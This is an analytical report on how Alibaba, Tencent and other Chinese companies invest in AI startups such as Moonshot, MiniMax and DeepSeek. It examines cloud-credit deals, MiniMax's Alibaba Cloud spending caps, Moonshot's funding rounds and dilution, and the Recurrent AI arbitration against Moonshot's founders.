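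Having both Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders was an advantage for Baichuan, because neither could easily treat it as its own and it could hope to do business with both. The platforms got a share of a possible winner for a modest sum and made sure that a rival didn't have Baichuan to itself.

The weakness of the arrangement is that an investor with a small stake has little reason to rescue a struggling startup alone, especially when the startup competes with the investor's own models. Suppose a platform owns 3% of a startup and gives it a discount on computing worth 100 million yuan. If the discount raises the startup's value by 200 million yuan, the platform's shares gain only 6 million, and the other shareholders get the rest. Baichuan had two of China's richest technology companies as shareholders, but it still stopped competing to build general-purpose models and moved into medicine.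 This doesn't prove that its backers let it down, since they may have agreed that medicine was the better business.

In July 2026 the platform Kuaishou sold stakes in Kling AI, its video-generation unit, in a $2.8 billion round that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu joined. All three investors have their own video generators. Alibaba now has an interest in at least three competing products: its own HappyHorse, MiniMax's Hailuo and Kling.

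Deng reported that Tencent sold some of its Kuaishou shares within days of backing Kling. Tencent already had an indirect interest in Kling through Kuaishou, so the two transactions left it with less of the short-video business and more of the AI unit. The investors and Kuaishou also all compete with ByteDance, whose Douyin app competes with Kuaishou's and whose video generator, Seedance, competes with Kling. It is only a guess that this brought them together, but it would help explain why Kuaishou was willing to let three rivals invest.

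### Other corporate investors

Internet companies with smaller AI operations have bought stakes too, as have manufacturers and telecom operators with little or no chatbot business to protect.

| Investor | Main business | Startups backed | What is known of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | Food delivery | Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek | 1–3 billion yuan in DeepSeek's second round |
| Xiaomi | Phones and cars | Zhipu, Baichuan | Unknown |
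| JD.com | Online shopping | DeepSeek, first round | Unknown |
| NetEase | Games | DeepSeek, both rounds | Unknown |
| miHoYo | Games | MiniMax | 6.4% before listing |
| CATL | Batteries | DeepSeek, both rounds | About 15 billion yuan, including its chairman's money |
| China Mobile | Telecoms | DeepSeek, second round | About 8 billion yuan |
| China Telecom | Telecoms | DeepSeek, second round | 2–8 billion yuan |

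The Shanghai company miHoYo, which makes the game Genshin Impact, held a stake in MiniMax more than twice the size of Tencent's. According to Yicai Global, miHoYo was one of MiniMax's early investors. The technology behind MiniMax's character chats has obvious uses in games.

Unlike miHoYo, Meituan competes directly with the companies it has backed, since it makes its own LongCat models. It also bought an AI startup, Light Year, outright in 2023. Xiaomi is in a similar position, since it makes its own MiMo models and can use them in its phones and cars.

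Most of the other names come from DeepSeek's second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026) summarizes the details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were again the two main investors. Other investors included the chipmakers SMIC and ChangXin Memory, the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the social media company Xiaohongshu. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and partly to have money in reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

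Several of these companies could help DeepSeek with more than money. SMIC and ChangXin make the kinds of chips that American export controls have made scarce, and vivo and Geely could put its models into phones and cars. The state-owned telecom operators run their own clouds and could become customers or competitors. It isn't clear from the reported sums whether any of these companies also signed a business contract with DeepSeek.

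Having so many shareholders reduces DeepSeek's reliance on any one of them. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the second round, which works out to only 1.3% of the company. Tencent and CATL, the largest outside investors, probably hold less than 7% between them, and the shares they bought in the first round carry no voting rights.

### ByteDance's absence

ByteDance is not on WireScreen's list of repeat investors or among the investors Yicai Global names in DeepSeek's second round. It has money to invest, since its planned AI purchases for 2026 total about eight times what Tencent put into DeepSeek.

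Part of the explanation is that in January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, ByteDance broke up its strategic investment team, moved the staff into its operating businesses and said it would cut back on investments that did little for those businesses. Chinese regulators were then putting pressure on large internet companies over their acquisitions. When the model startups began looking for money a year later, ByteDance no longer had a department like the ones through which Tencent and Alibaba found such deals.

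ByteDance also had less to gain from a stake than Alibaba, which could use investments to bring in cloud customers, or Tencent, which could use them to stay close to developers while it rebuilt Hunyuan. ByteDance had Douyin to promote its own chatbot, Doubao. By mid-2025 it was also handling more daily requests to its models from outside developers than any other Chinese company, according to Liu and Guan. It reached that position by cutting prices and releasing new models and apps quickly, and a stake of a few percent in Moonshot or MiniMax would have added little.

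ByteDance can still make money from the startups by renting them computing, and it can hire their researchers without buying shares. By not investing, it has given up paper profits like those Alibaba made when MiniMax listed, and it will gain nothing from its rivals' success if Doubao falls behind. But it can undercut any of the startups without reducing the value of its own investments.

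## Cloud credits and cloud contracts

ByteDance can sell computing to a startup without owning a stake in the startup. Alibaba has been both supplier and shareholder, and in early 2024 it paid for part of its stake in Moonshot with computing. The usual objection to such deals is that the supplier's revenue is circular, because the startup is spending what the supplier gave it. This objection fits the Moonshot purchase fairly well but fits MiniMax much less well, because MiniMax seems to have paid most of its large Alibaba bills with other investors' money.

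### How computing pays for shares

A cloud credit is a prepaid right to use an investor's computing services. Suppose a startup sells new shares for $100 million and the investor pays half in cash and half in credits. In the simplest version, the startup issues all the shares when the deal closes, so the investor has its full stake before it supplies any computing.

The startup can spend the $50 million in cash on anything, including salaries, but it can spend the credits only on the investor's cloud. The contract has to specify what a credit buys, when it expires and whether the cloud company must keep chips free for the startup. Credits for a sum of money buy less computing if prices rise. Credits for a fixed number of hours on a given chip avoid that risk, but the chip may be out of date by the time the startup uses them.

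In Alibaba's deals, the money behind the credits stayed in an escrow account and never reached the startup, according to one unnamed person quoted in *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a Financial Times report from May 2024 that the brokerage Futu republished. In escrow, a third party normally holds the money until both sides have met agreed conditions. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, transferred cash to startups that had agreed to spend it on their clouds.

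The same person said Alibaba could count the escrow money as incoming revenue, but didn't say when. Under the American accounting rules that Alibaba follows, a cloud company records revenue as it supplies the service, and until then it owes the customer that service. If a startup uses $10 million of credits in a quarter, the cloud company adds $10 million to that quarter's revenue. Credits granted in early 2024 could therefore have added to revenue in 2025 or later.

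The computing costs the investor less than its list price. At a gross margin of 60%, the low end of KrASIA's range for AI cloud work in China, computing with a list price of $50 million costs $20 million to supply. Much of that is the price of chips the cloud company has already bought, so the extra cost is lower if the chips would otherwise sit idle. But if every chip is in use, the startup displaces a paying customer, and the cost is the rent that customer would have paid.

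These differences change the real price of a stake. Suppose the investor in this example gets 20% of the startup, which makes the headline post-money valuation $500 million. Suppose also that other clouds charge 20% less than the investor's list price.

| How the computing is valued ($ million) | Cash | Computing | Total | Valuation implied by a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price | 50 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
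| Price at other clouds | 50 | 40 | 90 | 450 |
| Cost to an investor with chips to spare, at a 60% margin | 50 | 20 | 70 | 350 |
| Value to a startup that can't find chips elsewhere and would pay 20% above list price | 50 | 60 | 110 | 550 |

The press would report $500 million in every case. If the startup could have rented the same chips elsewhere for $40 million, it really sold a fifth of itself for $90 million. If the investor had spare chips, it gave up only $70 million. Both sides can be happy because the computing is worth twice as much to the startup as it costs the investor.

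The last row may best match conditions in China in 2024. One Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that computing was "actually more valuable than cash", because so few companies had a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips to rent out. On that view, the headline valuation was too low.

Besides giving up shares, the startup must spend half of the money it has raised on the investor's cloud, so it can't use that half to buy computing elsewhere or hire researchers. If someone buys the company, the investor's preferred shares would also normally entitle it to the full $100 million back before the founders receive anything, even though it spent only $20 million supplying the computing.

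Investors can also offer services other than cloud computing. Xiaohongshu offered startups promotion on its social media app in exchange for shares, according to two people quoted by the Financial Times.

### What Alibaba paid for 36% of Moonshot

Recent estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%. The highest figure comes from Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024, when it invested about $0.8 billion for approximately 36% of Moonshot, in preferred shares. That figure is reliable for spring 2024 but probably too high now, because Moonshot has sold many more shares since.

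The numbers in the report imply this valuation:

$0.8 billion / 36% = $2.2 billion

Press reports in February 2024, including Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024), put the valuation at $2.5 billion. At that valuation, $0.8 billion would have bought only 32%. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, since even $0.85 billion for 35.5% implies a valuation of less than $2.4 billion. Treating the $2.5 billion as a pre-money figure widens the gap, because the round raised $1 billion, so the post-money valuation would have been $3.5 billion and Alibaba's stake only 23%.

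A more likely explanation is that Alibaba bought some of its shares at a lower price. Its $0.8 billion is a total for the year, and Free Malaysia Today put Moonshot's valuation at $300 million when it first raised money. If Alibaba had invested $25 million at that valuation, it would have received 8.3% of the company, which the $1 billion round would have diluted to 5%. The other $775 million would have bought 31% in the round, for a total of 36%. This early purchase is hypothetical, but it shows that a small investment would be enough to explain the gap. Alibaba could also have bought some existing shares at a discount.

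Just under half of Alibaba's $800 million investment came as cloud credits, two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times. Alibaba declined to comment, and its annual report doesn't mention credits when describing the investment.

Zhu (2024), in *"Microsoft-OpenAI" model! Chinese "AI unicorn" has been invested all over*, wrote instead that Alibaba provided the whole $800 million as computing, but appears to have mistaken part of the investment for the whole. Zhu made a similar mistake about MiniMax, writing that Alibaba invested at least $600 million, when Zhang (2024) had reported that Alibaba was leading a round of that size with other investors, including HongShan. The Financial Times account is more specific and cites people with knowledge of the deal, so "just under half" is the better estimate.

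If half the payment was credits, the assumptions in the invented example give a rough estimate of the real price. Moonshot would have received cash and computing worth $720 million at other clouds' prices, which implies a valuation of $2 billion. If Alibaba had spare chips, it would have given up $560 million, which implies a valuation of about $1.6 billion.

Alibaba may well have had chips to spare in February 2024. The Financial Times reported that it had stocked up on Nvidia's A800 and H800 processors before the United States banned their sale to China, and that it wanted to earn money from them before a new generation made them less valuable. By May 2026, nearly all the AI chips in Alibaba's servers were in use. A similar payment in credits would then have cost the company much more, because it would have had to turn other customers away.

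### What MiniMax spends with Alibaba

MiniMax is the only one of these startups whose spending with a platform shareholder is known in detail. The Hong Kong exchange treats a shareholder with 10% or more of a listed company as an insider. Business between the two is a connected transaction, which the company must disclose and keep below an announced annual cap.

The amounts in MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) were small until 2025. The table compares them with MiniMax's research budget and revenue, using figures from the longer document it sent to shareholders, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026).

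| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases from Alibaba Cloud | 3.1 | 10.0 | 75.9 |
| Research and development spending | 70.0 | 189.0 | 252.8 |
| Purchases as a share of that spending | 4% | 5% | 30% |
| MiniMax's revenue | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |

MiniMax bought $75.6 million of services from Alibaba Cloud in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. Its revenue in those six months was $116.6 million, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It spent 65 cents with Alibaba for every dollar of revenue, down from 96 cents in 2025.

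The charge of circular revenue depends partly on when MiniMax bought cloud services. Alibaba led MiniMax's $654 million round in March 2024, but MiniMax bought only $10 million of services from Alibaba Cloud that year, equal to 1.5% of the round. If Alibaba paid for many of its shares in credits, MiniMax used few of them in 2024. The published figures don't separate credits from cash, so MiniMax could have used credits from 2024 to pay for some of its later purchases.

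MiniMax, which had used Alibaba's cloud since 2022, gave commercial reasons for the jump in 2025. It said that its growing business needed much more computing, and that after comparing several cloud companies it gave Alibaba a larger share of its orders because of Alibaba's prices, technical compatibility and reliability.

### How MiniMax set its new spending limits

When MiniMax listed in January 2026, it could spend up to $115 million with Alibaba Cloud that year, $125 million in 2027 and $135 million in 2028. By the end of June it had used 65.7% of the 2026 cap. On 26 August it proposed new caps of $300 million, $400 million and $500 million. The three-year ceiling rose by 220% to $1.2 billion, according to TechNode's *MiniMax raises Alibaba Cloud spending ceiling to $1.2 billion* (2026).

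The cap doesn't oblige MiniMax to spend anything. To reach $300 million in 2026, it would have to spend $224 million in the second half of the year, about three times as much as in the first.

The new cap for 2026 rests on money that MiniMax had just raised. In July it sold 35.6 million new shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. After costs this brought in about $2.03 billion. MiniMax planned to spend 80% of the money on AI infrastructure and research by the end of 2027, which was 17.5 months away:

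$1,620.7 million / 17.5 = $92.6 million a month

Gram Capital, the independent financial adviser that MiniMax appointed to review the caps, assumed that Alibaba Cloud would get 30% of this extra spending, the ratio from 2025. That came to $27.8 million a month. It then doubled the first-half purchases to get a full year at the existing pace, and added five and a half months of the new spending:

(2 × $75.6 million) + (5.5 × $27.8 million) = $304.1 million

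MiniMax set the 2027 cap by raising the 2026 cap by a third, in line with the growth of its research spending in 2025. For 2028 it added a further 25%. Gram Capital's method, with twelve months of extra spending, would have given about $485 million for 2027, well above the $400 million cap.

The calculations also depend heavily on the 30% ratio, which comes from a single year. The ratio was only 5% the year before. The caps are best read as rough planning figures, which show that MiniMax expects to buy far more from Alibaba but do not reliably predict how much.

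MiniMax's shareholders approved the cloud caps on 15 September with 99.99% of the votes, according to the company's *于2026年9月15日（星期二）举行的股东特别大会的投票表决结果* (2026). Alibaba had to abstain, and its executive on MiniMax's board, Chen Yingjie, had already abstained from the board's vote.

That total is a poor measure of outside shareholders' views, because 88% of the votes came from shares with ten votes each, most of which Yan Junjie controls. But holders of ordinary one-vote shares also cast 99.96% of their votes for the proposal, and holders of about 55% of the eligible one-vote shares voted. By comparison, at the same meeting they cast 8.4% of their votes against letting the directors issue more shares.

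### Is the revenue circular?

Suppose a cloud company grants $50 million of credits as part of a $100 million investment. Its accounts show the shares as an asset worth $100 million, so buying them doesn't reduce its profit. As the startup uses the credits, the cloud company records $50 million of revenue and, at a 60% margin, $30 million of gross profit. Both figures are legitimate, because it has supplied computing that cost money to provide. But they look like evidence of outside demand, even though the cloud company financed the purchase itself.

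Alibaba had reason to want such revenue in early 2024, because its cloud business had been growing at single-digit rates since 2022. In November 2023 it had cancelled a plan to list the business, and chief executive Eddie Wu had since taken direct charge of it and made it central to his growth plans, the Financial Times reported.

Moonshot's credits were large enough to affect Alibaba's cloud growth. They were worth up to 2.9 billion yuan, or about 0.7 billion a quarter if Moonshot used them evenly over a year. Digital Today's *Alibaba says it has finished early-stage AI investment and enters full commercialisation* reports that Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 38% to 41.6 billion yuan in a quarter of early 2026, so it must have been about 30 billion a year earlier. On those figures, the credits would have added two or three percentage points to growth for a year, when the business was growing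 at less than 10%.

Alibaba would probably have earned some of this revenue anyway. Free Malaysia Today reported that Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, had said the company's cloud hosted half of China's generative AI companies. Moonshot needed a lot of computing, and few other companies could have supplied it. No one outside the two companies knows how much Moonshot would have bought from Alibaba without the investment.

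For MiniMax, the charge is weaker because most or all of the money Alibaba Cloud will receive from the July fundraising appears to have come from other investors. Gram Capital's assumptions imply that Alibaba Cloud will receive about $486 million, nearly a quarter of the $2.03 billion raised. Alibaba seems to have bought no shares in the July share sale. Its 39.7 million shares were 12.6% of the company before the sale and 11.36% afterwards, the fall one would expect if it bought none.

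The sums are also too small to explain Alibaba's recent growth. MiniMax's purchases in the first half of 2026 averaged about 0.26 billion yuan a quarter. That is roughly 0.6% of the quarterly cloud revenue that Digital Today reported, and about 3% of the 8.97 billion yuan that Alibaba received from AI-related products in the same quarter. Other startups in which Alibaba holds shares presumably buy its cloud services too, but Alibaba doesn't publish a total for them.

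A better reason to doubt Alibaba's cloud revenue from MiniMax is that it depends on MiniMax's ability to keep raising money. MiniMax lost $251 million in 2025, even excluding share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of its preferred shares. By August 2026 it had used more than 70% of the money from its January listing. If investors lost interest in AI startups, Alibaba's stake would fall in value and MiniMax would have to cut back at the same time.

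### Prices, lock-in and scarce chips

Owning part of MiniMax gives Alibaba little reason to charge it a fair price. If Alibaba overcharged MiniMax by $10 million, Alibaba's cloud business would gain the full amount, while Alibaba would bear only about $1.1 million of the loss through its 11.36% stake. MiniMax's other shareholders would bear the rest, and the connected-transaction rules are their main protection.

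MiniMax's first defence is that it pays Alibaba Cloud's standard rates. This rules out a specially high price, but large customers often negotiate discounts, so the standard rates may not be a good deal for a company that could spend as much as $500 million a year by 2028.

The checks against other suppliers are stronger evidence. Before a new purchase, MiniMax's staff must compare Alibaba's price with those of at least two independent suppliers, and they must repeat the comparison every six months for key services. If they find a large difference, senior managers decide whether to renegotiate. However, staff may also consider delivery times and quality, so they don't have to choose the cheapest offer. MiniMax's independent directors and auditors review the dealings each year.

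Gram Capital tested these checks by taking one purchase from Alibaba in each of the first three quarters of 2026 and comparing it with two similar purchases from independent suppliers. Alibaba's terms were no worse in any of the three cases. Three purchases are a very small sample for a contract of this size, and Gram Capital relied on records that MiniMax provided. It also judged the pricing policy fair partly because other listed companies use similar ones, which shows only that such policies are common.

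Still, the sample contains useful evidence about lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier. MiniMax could provide records of comparable purchases from other suppliers in all three quarters, so it was buying similar services elsewhere. Because it uses several cloud companies, it can move work away from Alibaba more easily than a startup with a single supplier could.

Switching providers would still be expensive, because a startup may have to transfer huge amounts of data and adapt its software to different chips. MiniMax acknowledges that a cloud company could restrict its service or end a contract, and that finding a replacement could interrupt its products and raise its costs. The 30% ratio also understates MiniMax's dependence on Alibaba, because research spending includes salaries, so Alibaba's share of MiniMax's total cloud bill must be higher.

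Credits tie a startup to a cloud provider more strongly than an ordinary contract does, because a startup that leaves loses its unused credits. Moonshot started with nearly $400 million in credits, which gave it a good reason to train its models on Alibaba's machines even if another cloud offered a lower price.

MiniMax also negotiated its cloud purchases separately from a much smaller contract under which Alibaba buys access to MiniMax's models. This rebuts the suspicion that Alibaba became a customer in return for the cloud business. It doesn't show whether MiniMax promised to use Alibaba's cloud when Alibaba bought its shares, which matters more in judging whether the deals are circular.

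The scarcity of advanced chips makes the cloud purchases look genuine, since a startup that trains large models has to rent chips from someone, and the platforms have many of the chips available in China. But it also leaves startups with few alternatives, which weakens their position in negotiations. One person with knowledge of the deals told the Financial Times that startups had less power over cloud prices because they relied on the same internet companies for investment. Comparing suppliers doesn't help if they all charge high prices.

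Chip scarcity also makes credits riskier. Alibaba and Tencent are short of chips themselves and have turned more to Chinese ones, as Liu and Guan reported. A startup with $100 million of credits can't train a model if its supplier has no suitable chips free. The startup would need a contract that reserves specific machines, and no such terms are public for Moonshot.

### Other startups' cloud suppliers

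Much less is known about where the other startups get their computing. The Financial Times named Zhipu and 01.AI, along with Moonshot and MiniMax, in describing Alibaba's strategy of offering credits for shares, but it gave an amount only for Moonshot. 01.AI later set up its joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, so it is probably a customer. No public figures comparable to MiniMax's exist for Baichuan, StepFun or DeepSeek.

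Even MiniMax's disclosures cover only part of its cloud spending. Tencent owned 2.6% of MiniMax before the listing, below the 10% threshold. If MiniMax also rents computing from Tencent, these rules don't require MiniMax to publish the amount.

If Alibaba still owns at least 10% of Moonshot when Moonshot lists in Hong Kong, as it plans to, Moonshot will have to disclose what it buys from Alibaba Cloud, as MiniMax did. MiniMax might no longer have to publish its spending with Alibaba, or ask shareholders to approve it, if Alibaba's stake in MiniMax falls below 10%. In September MiniMax's shareholders allowed the directors to issue up to 69.8 million more shares, which would reduce Alibaba's stake to about 9.5% if MiniMax issued all of them and Alibaba bought none.

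## Moonshot AI's funding rounds and the 2024 arbitration

Alibaba probably owns about a fifth of Moonshot, well above the 10% at which Hong Kong's rules on connected transactions apply. It bought about 36% in the year to March 2024, paying partly in cloud credits, but Moonshot has since sold new shares in seven more rounds. Over that time, Moonshot's valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $50 billion, and its founders faced a legal claim from investors in their previous company.

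### From $300 million to $50 billion

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unknown | $300 million | Unknown |
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Alibaba (lead), HongShan, Xiaohongshu |
| August 2024 | $300 million | About $3.3 billion | Tencent and others |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG Capital (lead), Alibaba, Tencent |
| January–February 2026 | Over $700 million | $10 billion | Unknown |
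| March 2026 | About $700 million (estimate) | $18 billion | Unknown |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | Over $20 billion | Meituan (lead), China Mobile, CPE |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Undisclosed | $50 billion | Unknown |

Tencent joined Moonshot AI's funding round in August 2024, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Moonshot AI Scales Back Overseas Operations, Report Says*. *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China’s OpenAI* (Osawa and Liu) had reported talks with Tencent and others at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion. Adding the $300 million investment gives a post-money valuation of $3.3 billion, which explains why both figures circulate. The Next Web (2026) mentions a $3 billion round in December 2024, but this is probably the August round with the wrong date.

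Even if Tencent supplied the whole $300 million, it would have received 9.1% of Moonshot. Later rounds would have cut that to less than 6%, not counting any shares Tencent bought afterwards.

Moonshot then seems to have gone 16 months without a new round. DeepSeek was taking its users, and Kimi's monthly audience fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra's profile, *Moonshot AI*. Moonshot raised $500 million in December 2025. The venture firm IDG put in $150 million, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*, and Alibaba and Tencent both invested again.

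Published valuations for early 2026 differ widely because Moonshot raised money so often. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) gives a valuation of $10 billion for a January round and $18 billion in April. The higher figure comes from the next round. On 14 March, *Kimi's valuation has risen to 18 billion US dollars* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reported that Moonshot was raising $1 billion at that valuation. The correct valuation for the January–February round is therefore $10 billion.

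The amounts raised in these two rounds have to be worked out from totals. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) puts Moonshot's latest two rounds, as of mid-February, at more than $1.2 billion together. Subtracting December's $500 million leaves just over $700 million. EqualOcean counts more than $3.9 billion in the six months to May, which suggests that the March round also brought in about $700 million:

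3.9 − 0.5 − 0.7 − 2.0 = $0.7 billion

Moonshot's valuation more than doubled within weeks of the December round. Zhipu and MiniMax had just listed, and by April Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% from their offer price and MiniMax's more than 470%, according to Gordon. Investors could use those prices to judge what a private competitor might be worth. Moonshot's sales were also growing fast. GMT8 Press reported that after releasing its K2.5 model, the company earned more in 20 days than in all of 2025.

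Meituan's investment arm led the May round with more than $200 million, enough for about 1% of the company. By early June Moonshot was seeking another $1 billion to $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion, according to *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China's AI race intensifies* (Jiang, 2026). The release of Kimi K3 in July drew in more investors, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion, bringing its valuation to $35 billion. The headline of *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) gives that valuation in Singapore dollars.

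The $35 billion figure is probably post-money. A week earlier, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) had put the round's valuation at $31.5 billion, and adding $3.5 billion of new money makes exactly $35 billion.

Moonshot opened its last private round in August at a $50 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026), and Sacra reports that the round closed in October. The amount raised is not public.

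Before that last round, Moonshot had raised about $8.7 billion since February 2024. China Money Network's September total of more than $5.5 billion is therefore too low. It probably leaves out the July round, since it roughly matches what Moonshot had raised up to May.

Moonshot's sales have recently grown faster than its valuation. Its July valuation was about 117 times its annualised revenue in June, and its October valuation was about 50 times its annualised revenue in August, which Sacra puts at $1 billion. But annualised figures hold only if customers keep spending at the same rate, and Sacra says newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have already overtaken K3 on benchmarks.

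### How much of Moonshot Alibaba owns now

Each round reduces an existing shareholder's percentage by the fraction of the company that the new shares represent. In August 2024 Moonshot sold shares worth $0.3 billion at a post-money valuation of $3.3 billion. If Alibaba bought none of them, its stake fell to:

36% × (1 − 0.3 / 3.3) = 32.7%

The table repeats the calculation for each later round, treating every valuation as post-money.

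| Round | New shares as a fraction of the company | Alibaba's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 9.1% | 32.7% |
| December 2025 | 11.6% | 28.9% |
| January–February 2026 | 7.0% | 26.9% |
| March 2026 | 3.9% | 25.9% |
| May 2026 | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| July 2026 | 10.0% | 20.9% |

This estimate may be slightly too low because Alibaba bought some shares in December 2025. If it bought enough to keep its stake at 32.7% in that round, at a cost of about $160 million, it would have owned 23.7% after July. To keep 36%, it would have had to buy 36% of every round since March 2024, at a cost of about $2.8 billion, so the 36% figure is almost certainly out of date.

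The "mid-teens" estimate that WireScreen mentions is harder to reach, because new investors' money alone doesn't dilute Alibaba's stake that far, but several ordinary events together could. Each row in the next table adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Alibaba's stake |
|---|---|
| The rounds to July 2026 only | 20.9% |
| Moonshot raised $2 billion in October, at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion | 20.1% |
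| It also issued shares to staff equal to 10% of the enlarged company | 18.1% |
| Alibaba started with 32%, not 36% | 16.1% |

The last assumption is that other investors received some of their shares from the February 2024 round only after Alibaba's financial year ended in March. Those later shares would have cut Alibaba's stake to the 32% implied by the $2.5 billion valuation.

If Yang Zhilin or an early investor sells existing shares to a newcomer, Alibaba's percentage stays the same. If Alibaba sold a quarter of its shares, its stake would drop from 20.1% to 15.1%. A large sale by Alibaba before December 2025 seems unlikely, since it was still buying then.

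The best estimate of Alibaba's stake is therefore about 20%, though anything from 16% to 24% is plausible. At a valuation of $50 billion, a 20% stake is worth $10 billion, more than 12 times what Alibaba paid for its original 36%.

The February 2024 round left earlier shareholders with 60% of Moonshot, and the rounds to July 2026 would have reduced that to about 35%. Yang must therefore own less than 35% of the whole group, unless he has bought shares or the company has granted him new ones. The 51.8% stake that WireScreen found is only in the Beijing company.

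### The claim by Recurrent AI's investors

Before Moonshot, Yang and Zhang Yutao, now Moonshot's chief technology officer, co-founded Recurrent AI, which makes AI software for marketing and customer service. In November 2024 Recurrent and five of its investors began arbitration in Hong Kong against the two men. Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit, in which a tribunal makes a binding decision.

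The five investors were GSR Ventures, Eminence Ventures, Boyu Capital, WestSummit Capital and Zoo Capital, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration*. *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) also names Sequoia China. That is probably a mistake, because the firm, by then called HongShan, had invested in Moonshot only nine months earlier.

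The investors alleged that Yang and Zhang Yutao had set up Moonshot and started raising money for it without their consent. TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025) describes the missing consent as waivers, which are written agreements not to enforce a right. Venture investors commonly make founders promise to work only for the company and not to compete with it, so a founder who wants to start another company needs the investors to waive those promises.

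Recurrent's board eventually approved the separation. In a December 2024 social media post summarized by Sun, GSR's managing partner, Zhu Xiaohu, said that Recurrent had developed the Moonshot project internally for more than two years and that the board resolution came in January 2024, more than half a year late. Kimi was already on the market by then, and Alibaba's $1 billion round followed a month later.

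Zhu argued that even this late approval might be invalid because one of the directors, Zhang Yutong, had a conflict of interest. Zhang is a former managing partner at GSR, not the Moonshot co-founder with a similar name. Zhu accused her of concealing that she held 9 million Moonshot shares, or 14% of the company, while Recurrent's investors had received 9.5%. He said GSR had dismissed her for breaching her duties to its investors and to Recurrent's shareholders. She did not respond to a request for comment before Sun's article appeared.

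The founders' lawyer, David Morrison of MinterEllison, said the claim had no legal or factual basis and that the founders would file a counterclaim, according to TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024).

The timing of the objections gives the founders some support, because it suggests regret at having missed a good investment. TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) reports that several of Recurrent's backers had also invested in Moonshot, while GSR and others had not, and that some objected only after Alibaba's investment had raised Moonshot's value. But if Zhang Yutong did conceal her shares, GSR could hardly have objected to them earlier. How far the timing helps the founders depends largely on when GSR learned of the shares, which is not publicly known.

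The investors' exact demands are not public either, but they evidently wanted a larger share of Moonshot. Yang offered to give up some of his shares, but they thought the offer was too small. By late February 2025, both sides had made their payments to the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre and the tribunal was in place, but they had not reached a settlement.

No award or settlement appears to have become public since then. Hong Kong law keeps most arbitrations confidential, so the case may have ended without an announcement. By May 2026, The Next Web was describing the dispute as a brief setback in the past. TechNode also reported in February 2025 that Zhang Yutong might face a separate lawsuit over her duties. Apart from her dismissal, the outcome of that dispute is also unclear.

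The case shows that investors in a founder's first company can have a valuable claim on the next one without investing in it. Recurrent's investors had received 9.5% of Moonshot before they went to arbitration. If they still held that percentage at the end of 2024 and have kept their shares, later rounds would have reduced it to about 6%, worth $3 billion at the latest valuation.

But these rights did not stop Moonshot from launching its product before Recurrent's board had approved the separation, or Alibaba and Tencent from buying more shares while the claim was, as far as outsiders knew, unresolved. Because the claim was against the founders and not Moonshot, any shares awarded would probably come from the founders' holdings. That would leave Alibaba's percentage unchanged, though it could weaken Yang's control.

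A platform that backs a founder's second company still has reason to check that the first company's investors have signed their waivers. It also needs to know whether any director who approved the separation owns shares in the new business. Sun reported that two members of Alibaba's investment team who had worked on the deal had left and that there was discontent inside the company, but did not establish that the dispute caused the departures.

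### Plans to list

At the end of 2025, Yang told staff that Moonshot was in no hurry to go public. The company had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026).

By May 2026 Moonshot had changed its mind. It told shareholders that it would dismantle its offshore structure to meet Beijing's tighter requirements for overseas listings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In July it asked them to approve a Hong Kong listing.

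TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reported that Moonshot filed its application confidentially at the start of September. According to China Money Network, the company hoped to raise $3 billion and had hired Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and CICC. That is less than it had raised privately in July, so it may also have had other reasons to list, such as making it easier for early investors to sell their shares.

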